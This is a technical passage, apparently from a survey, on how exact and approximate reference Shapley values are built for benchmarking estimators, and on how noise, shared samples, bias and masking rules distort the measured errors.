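Muschalik and colleagues computed and stored the value of every coalition for all games with up to 16 players in the benchmark suite of their shapiq library. Estimators can look up these values instead of running the model again. The suite covers 100 combinations of application, dataset and model. Thies and colleagues evaluated every coalition in games with up to 25 players. A 25-player game has 33.6 million coalitions, and they usually explained 30 inputs per dataset, so a dataset with 25 features takes about a billion evaluations.

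Small games can give misleading comparisons because a realistic budget can cover much of the game. If an estimator averages over m coalitions drawn uniformly from N without replacement, its variance is (N − m)/(N − 1) times what it would be with replacement. A 12-player game has 4,096 coalitions, so sampling without replacement roughly halves the variance with a budget of 2,000 and removes 98% of it with a budget of 4,000. In a 100-player game, it would make almost no difference with either budget. A method that never repeats a coalition can therefore outperform others on small games through an advantage that disappears in larger ones.

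Some games with many players can still be solved exactly because many of their coalitions share a value. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study games that come from causal models, where v(S) is the expected outcome when the variables in S are forced to take given values. If the variables form a chain in which each affects the outcome only through the next, v(S) depends only on the last variable in S. A chain of 30 variables then has 31 distinct coalition values instead of about a billion. Other causal graphs with n variables can have up to 2^n distinct values. Their exact algorithm finds the groups of coalitions that must share a value and evaluates one coalition from each. Their estimator uses the same groups, and its error falls to machine precision once the budget reaches the number of groups.

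### Building a game from known terms

A synthetic game can be much larger if its terms have known Shapley values. The usual building block is the unanimity game of a group K, which has value 1 if all members of K are present and 0 otherwise. A sum-of-unanimity game adds up such terms:

v(S) = Σ_{K ⊆ S} θ_K

where the coefficients θ_K are usually random numbers.

The Shapley values follow from looking at one term at a time. In any joining order, the value of the unanimity game rises from 0 to 1 when the last member of K arrives, so that player adds 1 and all others add 0. Each member of K is equally likely to be last, which gives each of them a Shapley value of 1/|K|. Players outside K get nothing. Adding up the terms gives

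φᵢ = Σ_{K ∋ i} θ_K / |K|

This shortcut gave (8, 4, 1) in the original three-player game, whose coefficients are 4 for {1}, 6 for {1,2} and 3 for {1,2,3}.

Interactions can be computed in almost the same way. The Shapley interaction index of a group J treats J as a single player who joins the others in random order. A term K that contains J counts only if J arrives after the other |K| − |J| members, which has probability 1/(|K| − |J| + 1). For players 1 and 2 this gives 6 + 3/2 = 7.5, as before.

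The computation needed for the reference value depends on the number of terms and hardly at all on the number of players. Every game with v(∅) = 0 can be written as a sum of this kind, but it may need 2^n − 1 terms, so in practice the method is limited to testing on games with few terms, though how few varies a lot. One of the games that Thies and colleagues use has 90 players but only ten terms, none with more than ten players. On average, at least 27 of the 90 players appear in no term and so have a Shapley value of zero.

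Liu and colleagues tested their estimator EASE on much denser games. With 40 players, they included all 820 groups of one or two players and 1,600 random groups of three to 39. The parameter η sets the small groups' share of the coefficients' total variance. They compared EASE with RegressionMSR, using an additive surrogate for both so that the methods differed only in sampling and fitting. EASE had the lower error throughout at η = 0.25, but its lead narrowed as η rose to 0.5 and then 0.75. EASE samples more often where the surrogate fits badly, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this helps less when the surrogate fits better overall.

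The reference was exact in all three games, so reference error can't explain the change. A comparison run only at η = 0.75 would have made the two methods look more alike. However, Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times on a single game per η, so the trend is based on three random games.

The large groups also contribute less to the Shapley values than their share of the coefficient variance suggests, because the formula divides each coefficient by the size of its group. At η = 0.25 they have 75% of the coefficient variance but account for about 30% of the expected squared length of the reference vector. At η = 0.75 they account for less than 5%.

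Liu and colleagues also tried a version of EASE with a richer surrogate that lets each player's effect vary with coalition size. With 40 players, it did about as well as the simple version, but with 80 and 160 it did worse. The total budget stayed at 160,000 evaluations, so the larger games had fewer evaluations per player to fit the richer surrogate.

### Exact algorithms for particular models

Tree ensembles are the most common source of exact reference values for large games that come from real models. Suppose that absent features take their values from one row of background data. The feature tested at a split then matters only if the explained input and the background row take different branches, in which case its presence decides which branch is followed. Each leaf therefore requires certain players (features) to be present and others to be absent, as in ProxySHAP's surrogate. Thies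 and colleagues apply the same leaf formula to the explained model, sum the results over the leaves of all its trees and average over 50 background rows. Their largest game has 1,776 players.

For graph neural networks, the exact reference values come from an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ. In a molecule, a two-layer network computes each atom's representation from atoms at most two bonds away. If the prediction is a sum over these representations, the game splits into a small game for each neighbourhood, which the algorithm can enumerate. This gave exact reference values for molecules with 35 atoms, where the full game has 34 billion coalitions.

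Some models multiply the effects of their features instead of adding them. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, give a method for product games, where v(S) is the product of a factor uⱼ for each player in S and v(∅) = 1. Let every player arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all joining orders equally likely. If player i arrives at time t, each other player is already there with probability t, and so contributes an average factor of 1 − t + t·uⱼ. The arrivals are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

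φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ Π_{j≠i} (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt

With factors 2, 3 and 4, player 1 gets the integral of (1 + 2t)(1 + 3t) from t = 0 to 1, which is 5.5. Players 2 and 3 get 8 and 9.5. The total is 23, which equals v(N) − v(∅) = 24 − 1.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum of the integrand's values at specially chosen points, can evaluate this integral exactly. The integrand is a polynomial of degree n − 1, so n/2 points, rounded up, are enough. In the example, two points give 5.5, while one point gives 5. If a small error is acceptable, QuadraSHAP computes an error bound from the factors and uses the smallest number of points for which that bound is small enough. For models with 1,000 features and an error of at most 10⁻⁶, the median number of points was between 4 and 43, depending on the type of model, whereas exact evaluation takes 500.

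The method extends to sums of products and to factors for absent players. It covers the relative hazard in a Cox survival model, the expected count in a Poisson regression and the odds in a logistic regression. It doesn't cover the probability in a logistic regression, for which exact computation is #P-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected. A benchmark built on odds therefore tests estimators on a different game from the one users have to solve when they explain probabilities.

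### When exact algorithms meet rounding error

These algorithms are exact on paper, but standard double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so two mathematically equal formulas can give different answers. Thies and colleagues first derive the contribution of a leaf as a sum of binomial coefficients with alternating signs, which simplifies to the leaf formula for the Shapley value. For example, a leaf with value 1 might require one player to be present and 60 others to be absent. The leaf formula gives that one player 1/61, or about 0.016. The terms of the alternating sum reach 4 × 10¹⁵, where rounding alone causes errors of a few tenths, so the result would be meaningless. The problem doesn't arise with trees of depth six.

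Fast tree algorithms have a similar problem. Linear TreeShap (2022) represents paths through the tree as polynomials. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that recovering a polynomial's coefficients from its values requires inverting an ill-conditioned matrix, which magnifies small errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), by Li, Yu and Low, describes an early version of Linear TreeShap that was less stable than the published one, and suggests that its details were never published for this reason. Their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, as QuadraSHAP does, and doesn't need this inversion.

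Long products can be too small for a computer to represent. Multiplying 396,065 factors of 0.99, for example, gives about 10⁻¹⁷²⁹, which is stored as zero. QuadraSHAP avoids this by adding logarithms and keeping track of signs. The result still has rounding error, which QuadraSHAP's certificate doesn't include because it covers only integration error.

One of its experiments probably shows the remaining rounding error. Mohammadi and colleagues explained a Cox model with 396,065 features, first with the full 198,033 points, which took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor, and then with certified budgets. The results were:

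| Tolerance | Points | Largest difference from the full calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 37–49 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 |
| 10⁻³ | 39–51 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 41–53 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.36 |

The difference stays the same as points are added, whereas integration error should shrink with each one, so the difference may well come from rounding. The table can't show whether the short calculation or the full one is less accurate. In another test, with 1,000 features, the largest error was 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on a CPU and 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ on a GPU.

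Differences of this size are negligible when the estimators under test have errors of 10⁻³, but they matter for methods that become nearly exact, such as the causal estimator of Witter, Parafita and colleagues. Below a certain level, the measured error is mostly the rounding error of the reference.

### A limit formula for many datasets

When the players are datasets, there may be thousands of them and no tree or product structure to exploit. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the Shapley value that becomes accurate as the number of players grows. It assumes that the datasets other than the one being valued are independent draws from a common population, and that v depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data.

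Suppose dataset i has mᵢ records and the average dataset has m̄. If k other datasets are already in the pool, dataset i makes up a share of about mᵢ/(k·m̄) once it joins. Let cᵢ be the rate at which v changes as the pool shifts from the population average towards dataset i. The marginal contribution is then about cᵢ·mᵢ/(k·m̄). The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same weight, 1/n, so

φᵢ ≈ (cᵢ·mᵢ/m̄) · Hₙ₋₁/n

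where Hₙ₋₁ is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

The formula's expected error is of order 1/n, but the Shapley value itself shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, so the relative error falls only as 1/log n. Going from 50 to 3,500 players roughly halves the relative error, and halving it again would take about 12 million players. One source of error is that the formula omits the value of dataset i on its own, which also has a weight of 1/n.

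Tamine and colleagues used the formula as the reference for three estimators in a synthetic benchmark with 50 to 3,500 players, repeated 30 times. All three estimators came closer to the formula as n grew. This supports the formula, but it is a weak basis for ranking the estimators, because even a perfect estimator would differ from the reference by the formula's error. An estimator that makes the same approximation as the formula could score better than the true Shapley value. The paper also gives the mean dataset size as 25, but the sizes are uniform between 1 and 50, so the mean is 25.5. If the calculation used 25, the reference is 2% too high for any number of players.

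The benchmark's v is a smooth function of an average feature vector, and every population quantity is known. A trained model's accuracy may not be smooth in this way, and Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude many practical cases.

### How the choice of games affects the ranking

Muschalik and colleagues used exact reference values throughout and still found that the ranking of estimators varied strongly between applications. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP did best at explaining individual predictions, while SVARM and its extension to interactions did best at valuing data and choosing members of a model ensemble. SVARM and its extension stratify coalitions by size, which suits games where a coalition's size strongly affects its value, as it does when the coalition is a training set.

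Enumeration also let them break each game down into its unanimity terms. The data valuation games had more of their weight in high-order terms, which involve large groups of players, than the games that explain predictions. Regression methods lost accuracy when these terms dominated. A benchmark with only one kind of game would have produced a clear winner, but which method won would have depended on the kind of game.

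Tree references create a more specific problem, the possible advantage of a tree surrogate such as ProxySHAP's on tree models. Thies and colleagues concede the point but reply that they also tested ProxySHAP on models that are not trees, and that it kept its lead there. Their list of datasets shows how far this answers the objection:

| Explained model | Datasets | Players |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 22 | 12–25 |
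| Image and language networks | 6 | 14–25 |
| Graph neural networks | 2 | 25 and 35 |
| Tree ensembles | 24 | 30–1,776 |

The reply is convincing for games with up to 25 players, since none of those models is a tree. Above 25 players, all the datasets use tree ensembles except the 35-atom graph game, which is one of the few games where a linear surrogate with interaction terms beat the tree surrogate. Thies and colleagues also ran synthetic games with 70 and 90 players, but these aren't neutral either, because a unanimity term is itself a small tree, with one leaf for the coalitions that contain the whole group. The results for large games therefore don't show how much of ProxySHAP's lead depends on the explained model being a tree.

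Many of these games also have limited high-order interactions. A tree of depth six, or a sum of such trees, can't contain interactions among more than six features. Six is the default depth in XGBoost, one of the two tree libraries that Thies and colleagues used with default settings. When they tuned the surrogate for games with many players, they often ended up with about 2,000 trees with a depth of around three. This may mean that those games depend mostly on interactions within small groups of players, although shallow trees also make sense when there are few samples per player.

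The results for EASE fit the same pattern. Liu and colleagues computed exact reference values for an image classifier with 16 patches by enumeration, and for random forests with 30, 79 and 101 features by a tree algorithm. EASE's advantage was especially clear on the image classifier and smaller on the forests, where RegressionMSR came close. They attribute the smaller advantage to the forests being nearly additive, like the synthetic games with high η.

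Product games show that a game can have strong high-order interactions and still have an exact reference. Multiplying out the factors uⱼ gives a sum of unanimity terms, in which the coefficient of a group is the product of uⱼ − 1 over its members. With 100 factors of 1.1, groups of six or more players account for 90% of v(N). Such a game is still very regular. Its logarithm is additive, so a surrogate fitted to the logarithm would match it exactly.

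It is hard to establish whether large neural networks have stronger high-order interactions than these benchmark games, because breaking a game into unanimity terms requires evaluating every coalition. A researcher can group a network's inputs into 16 or 20 players and evaluate all of their coalitions, but the grouped game may have a different structure from the original. Thies and colleagues had no exact reference for their games of 60 to 72 players on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They instead measured how well the estimated interactions predicted CLIP's output on other coalitions, which is not the same as measuring the error of the estimates.

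## When a high-sample estimate serves as the reference

The exact methods usually do not apply to large neural networks, or to games in which every evaluation requires training a model. In these cases, researchers often run an ordinary sampling estimator with a much larger budget than the methods under test, and measure errors against its estimate.

A high-sample estimate is a reasonable reference when there are too many coalitions to enumerate, as with fifty players, who can form 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Permutation sampling converges for any game, and its squared error falls in proportion to 1/M for M joining orders, so a researcher can work out how large M has to be.

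Liu and colleagues used a high-sample estimate as the reference for two of the games on which they tested EASE. The players are the 50 US states, and v(S) measures how well a model trained on 500 census records from each state in S predicts incomes in Pennsylvania. The reference is an independent run of Li and Yu's OFA estimator with 4,000 evaluations per player, or 200,000 in total. The methods under test had up to 200 evaluations per player.

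A large sample can also serve as a working estimate. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, studied which values should replace the absent inputs of a neural network. To choose a sample size, they repeated permutation sampling on 20 inputs. Above 1,000 samples, two runs usually differed by less than 10% of the size of the estimates, so they used 1,000 samples in all other experiments.

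An estimate that differs by 10% between runs is accurate enough to explain a prediction, but a reference for ranking estimators has to be more accurate. If the errors are normally distributed, that difference corresponds to a normalised squared error of about 0.008. Leverage SHAP's median error on the crime data was 0.009, so a reference this noisy would nearly have doubled it.

### Independent noise raises every measured error

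Let the estimate be φ + e and the reference φ + η, where e and η are their errors. The measured squared error is then

‖e − η‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖η‖² − 2·e·η

where e·η is the sum over players of the products of the two errors. If the reference is unbiased and independent of the estimate, the last term averages to zero. The measured error is therefore the true error plus the variance of the reference.

In the three-player game, a reference computed from M independent orders has variance 36/M. With M = 1,000, this adds 0.036 to every method's error. Two methods with true errors of 0.01 and 0.04 then appear to have errors of 0.046 and 0.076, so the larger error appears to be 1.65 times the smaller instead of four times. The difference is still 0.03, and the ranking doesn't change.

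The same noise also flattens convergence curves. As a method's own error approaches zero, its measured error levels off at 0.036, which is easy to mistake for bias in the method.

A reference built from ten times as many samples as the methods under test can still be too noisy if its variance isn't small compared with the error of the best method. With 100 orders, permutation sampling has a squared error of 0.36, or 0.03 if the orders come in pairs with their reverses. Measured against a reference built from 1,000 independent orders, these errors become 0.396 and 0.066, which halves the twelvefold gap. If the 1,000 reference orders also come in reversed pairs, the reference has a variance of only 0.003, and the measured gap is elevenfold. It is therefore worth building the reference with the most efficient unbiased estimator available.

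The same arithmetic applies to the 50-state games. If OFA's squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of evaluations, the reference has one twentieth of OFA's squared error at the largest tested budget. A method that is truly 20 times as accurate as OFA would then look 10.5 times as accurate, and even a perfect one would look only 21 times as accurate. EASE had a clear lead in both games, and its true advantage may be larger because noise in the reference makes such a lead look smaller.

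Liu and colleagues averaged each method over 20 runs, but a benchmark normally computes its reference only once per game, so averaging over more runs of the methods doesn't reduce the reference's error. This error hardly affects comparisons between unbiased methods, because the same ‖η‖² appears in every measured error.

With a biased method, the term −2·e·η no longer averages out over runs. Suppose a method always overestimates player 1's value by 0.14 and underestimates player 2's by the same amount, so its true squared error is 0.04. Against one fixed reference of 1,000 orders, the term has a standard deviation of 0.07. The method can therefore look much better or much worse than an unbiased competitor, depending on the direction of the reference's error.

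### Shared samples hide part of the error

A reference can lower the measured error if it includes the samples used in the estimate under test. This happens when a researcher plots the convergence of one long run against its own final value. It can also happen by accident, if the estimate and the reference start from the same random seed and so draw the same first m orders.

Suppose the reference averages M orders and the estimate averages the first m of them. The reference is then a mixture of the estimate, with weight m/M, and an independent average of the other M − m orders. Subtracting it from the estimate leaves (M − m)/M times the difference between the two independent averages. In the three-player game, the expected squared error is therefore

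((M − m)/M)² · [36/m + 36/(M − m)] = 36·(1/m − 1/M)

With m = 500 and M = 1,000, the measured error is 0.036, although the true error is 0.072. An independent reference of the same size would give a measured error of 0.108. At m = M, the measured error is zero because the estimate and the reference are identical.

Sharing orders with the reference can reverse a ranking if only one method benefits from it. A competitor with a true error of 0.04 and its own random draws would have a measured error of 0.076. It would look about half as accurate as permutation sampling with 500 shared orders, although it is almost twice as accurate.

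The shape of the convergence curve can reveal the problem. On logarithmic axes, the true error of an unbiased sampling average falls along a straight line. When the reference is independent of the estimate, noise in the reference makes the measured curve level off. If the two share samples, the curve bends downwards instead.

### Shared bias can reverse a ranking

More sampling reduces both of these distortions, but it doesn't remove a bias in the reference. For example, suppose truncated permutation sampling cuts off each order once the coalition's value is within 3 of v(N) = 13. In the three-player game, this only affects the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, where the first two players already reach 10. Player 3 gets 0 instead of 3 in each of them, so the method converges to (8, 4, 0) instead of (8, 4, 1).

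The total variance falls from 36/m to 34/m, because player 3's estimate is now always zero, but there is a squared bias of 1. With 100 orders per method and a truncated reference of 10,000 orders, the expected errors are:

| Method | True squared error | Measured squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Truncated permutation sampling | 1.34 | 0.34 |

The truncated method looks four times as accurate as the unbiased one, although its true error is almost four times as large. Using more samples for the reference would only bring it closer to the wrong value.

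Checking whether repeated runs agree doesn't detect this problem. Two truncated references of 10,000 orders have an expected squared distance of only 0.007 between them, but both are off by 1.

Some biased methods even give identical results on every run. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) explained one prediction 20 times using KernelSHAP with a budget of 200 coalitions, selecting four features each time. Of the features that appeared in any explanation, 74% appeared in all 20. To remove this variation, they enumerate the coalitions group by group in a fixed order, starting with those that have exactly one player present or one absent. If the budget runs out exactly at the end of a group, every run gives the same answer.

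Using only the first group makes the method fast and fully repeatable, but it does not always give the Shapley values. In a four-player game with value 1 if players 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each of those three players and 0 for player 4, who never changes the value of any coalition. Fitting KernelSHAP only to the first group gives 0.375 for each of the three and −0.125 for player 4. Kelodjou and colleagues reasonably present this variant as a separate attribution method. If it were used as a reference for Shapley values, however, an estimator that correctly gave player 4 a value of 0 would be recorded as having an error of 0.125.

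An estimator with low error at a small budget can also make a poor reference. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict Shapley values directly from an input, using estimates from few samples as labels. Of the three estimators they tried, SGD-Shapley, which solves the regression by gradient descent, often had the lowest squared error. The networks trained on its labels still performed poorly, because training on many labels averages out their variance but not their bias. Drawing more samples for a reference has the same effect, so bias should be the main criterion for choosing its estimator.

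Sometimes the experimental setup biases the reference. The data valuation experiments of Covert and colleagues avoid truncation, but for the tabular datasets they leave out coalitions with fewer than five training points. With 1,000 points, those coalitions have 0.5% of the total weight in the Shapley value, but a point can change a model's accuracy most when there is little other data. The estimates and the reference both leave out these coalitions, so comparing the two doesn't measure the effect of the omission. A reference computed with a different masking rule from the estimates is biased in a similar way.

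### Correcting for the reference's error

Covert and colleagues give a formula that relates the error measured against noisy labels to the true error. It applies equally to an imperfect reference, provided its noise is independent of the estimates under test. Let D be the average squared distance between estimate and reference, V the variance of the reference and B its squared bias. The true mean squared error L then satisfies

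(√(D − V) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(D − V) + √B)²

Subtracting V from D gives the squared distance between the estimate and the average value of the reference. That average is √B away from the truth, so by the triangle inequality, the distance from the estimate to the truth differs from √(D − V) by at most √B.

For the truncated reference, B is 1 and V is 0.0034. The bounds put the true error of permutation sampling between 0.03 and 4.69, and that of the truncated method between 0.17 and 2.51. Each interval contains the true error, 0.36 and 1.34 respectively, but the intervals overlap so much that they don't show which method is better. In practice, B is also usually unknown. If B is zero, the two bounds coincide and L = D − V.

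The first correction is therefore to subtract the estimated variance of the reference from each measured error. For permutation sampling, the researcher can estimate this variance from the orders used to compute the reference. She computes the sample variance of each player's marginal contributions, adds these variances up and divides by M. In the three-player game, the estimate is about 36/1,000 = 0.036, and subtracting it from the measured errors of 0.046 and 0.076 recovers 0.01 and 0.04.

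A regression estimator doesn't provide a contribution for each sample, but a researcher can split its budget into several independent batches and fit each one separately. The variation between the batch estimates shows how noisy their average is.

The second correction uses two references, r and r′, and needs no formula for their variance. Instead of squaring one difference, it multiplies the two differences player by player and adds up the products:

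(φ̂ − r)·(φ̂ − r′)

If an estimate has error e and two references have errors η and η′, the dot product of the estimate's differences from the two references is (e − η)·(e − η′) = ‖e‖² − e·η − e·η′ + η·η′. When both references are unbiased and independent of each other and of the estimate, the last three terms average to zero, leaving the true squared error. The ordinary squared error uses a single reference, so it multiplies that reference's noise by itself and contains ‖η‖².

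The second correction doesn't require a second full-size reference, because the product can also be written as

‖φ̂ − (r + r′)/2‖² − ‖r − r′‖²/4

This equals the ordinary squared error against the average of the two references, minus an estimate of that average's variance. A researcher can therefore split a planned run of 1,000 orders into two independent halves, use the average of their estimates as the reference, and subtract a quarter of the squared distance between them from the squared error. In the three-player game, the expected value of the subtracted amount is 0.036, the same as in the first correction.

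Both corrections remove the average effect of the noise, but not the error of a particular reference. With 1,000 orders, ‖η‖² has a mean of 0.036 and, assuming normal errors, a standard deviation of about 0.047, so a true error of 0.01 can come out as −0.02 or 0.06 after the first correction. The second correction is noisier, with a standard deviation of at least 0.066, because two halves give a rougher estimate of the variance.

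The remedy is to average over many games, each with its own reference. With 100 similar games, the first correction leaves a standard deviation of about 0.005. Negative values have to stay in the average because replacing them with zero would make it too high.

Neither correction removes bias in the reference. Two truncated references share the bias of 1, so multiplying the differences would still give an error of 1.36 for permutation sampling. If the estimate uses only the first m of the reference's M orders, the measured error is too low by 36/M, so the correction is to add the reference's variance instead of subtracting it. A new, independent reference avoids the problem of shared samples.

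### When the reference does no harm

Errors measured against an independent and unbiased reference are reliable if the reference's variance is far below the error of the best method. The image experiments of Covert and colleagues meet this condition. They divided each image into 196 patches and, for the reference, ran KernelSHAP with a million samples on 100 images. The networks they trained were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. If KernelSHAP's squared error falls in proportion to the number of samples, noise in the reference adds 1% to 4% to the networks' measured errors. KernelSHAP may have a small bias, but the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance as the number of samples grows.

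The reported correlations allow a similar check for data valuation. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, estimates from five samples per training image had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference, and the predictions of a network trained on those estimates had a correlation of 0.81. If the noise is independent of the true scores, a correlation of 0.58 means that the noise variance is about twice the variance of the scores. The reference used 10,000 samples, which lowers this ratio to about 0.001. A reference with a hundred times that noise variance would have lowered the correlations by only about 5%.

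Much noisier references are enough to choose the best of several unbiased methods, because independent noise adds the same expected amount to every error. Covert and colleagues relied on this to decide when to stop training. They compared versions of the CIFAR-10 network by their errors against separate estimates that used one sample per image. Those errors were far too high, but by about the same amount for every version, because they were averaged over many images.

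A noisy reference is also harmless when the result is a difference between two errors. It causes more trouble for ratios, such as a claim that one method is ten times as accurate as another, and for claims that a method has converged.

### A text benchmark with a noisy reference

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) used a much noisier reference in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained two classifiers based on the language model BERT. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other classifies the logical relation between two sentences from the MNLI dataset. The players are the tokens of the text.

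They first ran each estimator with five random seeds on 500 texts per dataset and compared the runs with each other. In each cell of this table, the first number is for Yelp and the second for MNLI:

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Shared tokens in top five | Mean squared difference | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 / 0.75 | 3.41 / 3.54 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 184 / 128 |
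| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.43 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 1.9 / 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 / 0.24 | 1.09 / 1.79 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 3.5 / 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 / 0.52 | 2.45 / 3.19 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 33 / 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 / 0.76 | 3.73 / 4.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 123 / 89 |

Sample counts for KernelSHAP and permutation sampling aren't comparable, because one KernelSHAP sample takes one evaluation, while one joining order takes about one per token. Permutation sampling with 25 orders therefore took longer than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples.

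Agreement between runs can be misleading, as it is for KernelSHAP with 25 samples. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounds to zero, but their rankings have almost nothing in common. A likely reason is that 25 coalitions can't determine the scores of more than 25 tokens, and many regression solvers then return small values for all of them, which differ little between runs however the tokens are ranked. Against the permutation sampling reference, the same estimates had a mean squared error of 0.043. Random variation accounts for at most 0.006 of this, so nearly all of it is bias.

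Yang and colleagues chose permutation sampling with 25 orders as the reference because they considered it the most stable estimator. The rank correlation on Yelp supports this, but on MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was at least as stable by every measure and took less time.

The first correction lets us compare the accuracy of KernelSHAP and the reference directly. On MNLI, a second run of permutation sampling had a mean squared error of 0.019 against the reference. The two runs are equally noisy, so each has a variance of about half that, or 0.0095. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples had a measured error of 0.0125, which leaves 0.003 after subtracting the reference's variance, about a third of the reference's own error. On Yelp, the same calculation gives 0.0029 for KernelSHAP and 0.0033 for the reference.

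The choice of reference depends on the error measure. KernelSHAP was better at identifying the top five tokens on both datasets, while permutation sampling ranked the whole text more consistently on Yelp. This may be because most tokens hardly affect the output. In permutation sampling, these tokens have small marginal contributions, so their estimates have little noise. KernelSHAP's regression spreads noise over all tokens, which changes the order of the low-ranked ones.

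Yang and colleagues then trained a BERT-based network to predict a text's scores in a single pass. They used the 25-order estimates both as training labels and as the reference for testing the network. The network's rank correlation with the reference was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 for KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

Using the same estimator twice is less circular than it sounds, because the network can't predict the random errors in the reference for a new text. These errors lower both the network's score and the best possible score. If rank correlations behave like ordinary correlations, independent noise in the reference multiplies the correlation with the exact Shapley values by the square root of the correlation between two reference runs. The exact values would then have a correlation of √0.84 ≈ 0.92 with the reference on Yelp and √0.75 ≈ 0.87 on MNLI.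 Dividing the network's scores by these factors raises them to about 0.67 and 0.48.

Yang and colleagues present the score of a second reference run, 0.84 on Yelp, as an upper bound, but a more accurate estimator could exceed it. For example, in their results on Yelp, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples have a correlation of 0.70. If KernelSHAP were the reference, permutation sampling would score 0.70 and a second KernelSHAP run only about 0.63.

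They also tested permutation sampling with two, three and five orders, which makes it possible to check for shared samples. If the correlation between two independent runs of m orders has the form r(m) = m/(m + k), the value for 25 orders determines k. The correlation with the reference should then be √(r(m)·r(25)) for independent orders and √(r(m)/r(25)) if the reference includes them:

| Dataset | Orders | Reported | Expected if independent | Expected if shared |
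|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Yelp | 5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| MNLI | 2 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MNLI | 3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| MNLI | 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The reported values are close to those expected for independent orders, so the reference probably didn't share samples with these estimates. The network's ranking was about as close to the reference as a ranking from three orders on Yelp and two on MNLI, although the network took less than 50 milliseconds per text.

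The network's squared errors are harder to explain. On Yelp, two reference runs have a mean squared difference of 0.0066, so the reference has a variance of about 0.0033. No method independent of this noise should have an average squared error below that, but the network's reported error is 0.0000045, more than 700 times lower. On MNLI, its reported error of 0.0096 is almost exactly the variance of the reference. That would make the network nearly perfect, which doesn't fit a rank correlation of 0.42. The network's errors are probably on a different scale from the others, perhaps because of rescaling or because the average includes padding. Yang and colleagues advise readers to rely on the rank correlation, but they also report that the network had the lowest squared error of all the approximation methods.

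*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) contains the same evaluation, with permutation sampling at 25 orders as the proxy for exact values and the same correlations of 0.61 and 0.42. Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stronger design in their 50-state games, because the reference is independent and has 20 times the largest tested budget.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses learned predictors for a different purpose, to compare several definitions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent absent features. These definitions often come with their own estimation algorithms, so differences in estimation error can look like differences between the definitions. Training the same kind of predictor for every definition removes the differences between algorithms. Each predictor still has some error, which may be larger for definitions whose values are harder to learn.

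## References built on a different rule for missing features

If a reference and an estimate use different masking rules, they are computed for different games. The measured error then includes the distance between the two games' Shapley values, and evaluating more coalitions for either one doesn't remove that distance.

### Three rules, three exact answers

Let f be the model and x the input to explain. Three masking rules are common:

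- The baseline rule gives each absent feature a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's average.
- The marginal rule fills in the absent features from a row of background data, usually other inputs from the same dataset, and averages the model's output over many rows. It ignores anything that the present features reveal about the absent ones. Some authors call the resulting Shapley values interventional.
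- The conditional rule averages only over values that the absent features take when the present features have the values in x. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where X is a random input and X_S is the part of it that belongs to S. Some authors call these Shapley values observational.

Take a model that multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If one feature has the value a, the other is then 0.5a on average. For the input (2, 1), with a prediction of 2, the rules give:

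| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (both averages) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | (1.5, 0) |

Under the conditional rule, feature 2 gets an attribution of zero. Once feature 1 is known to be 2, the expected value of feature 2 is already its actual value, 1, so learning it changes nothing. Learning feature 2 alone also leaves the expected product at 0.5, the same as with no information.

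All three answers are exact. A perfect estimator of the marginal values would still have a squared error of 1.125 against the conditional reference, or 0.5 after normalising. For a correlation of ρ, the squared distance between the marginal and conditional values is 4.5ρ², so the two rules give the same values when the features are independent.

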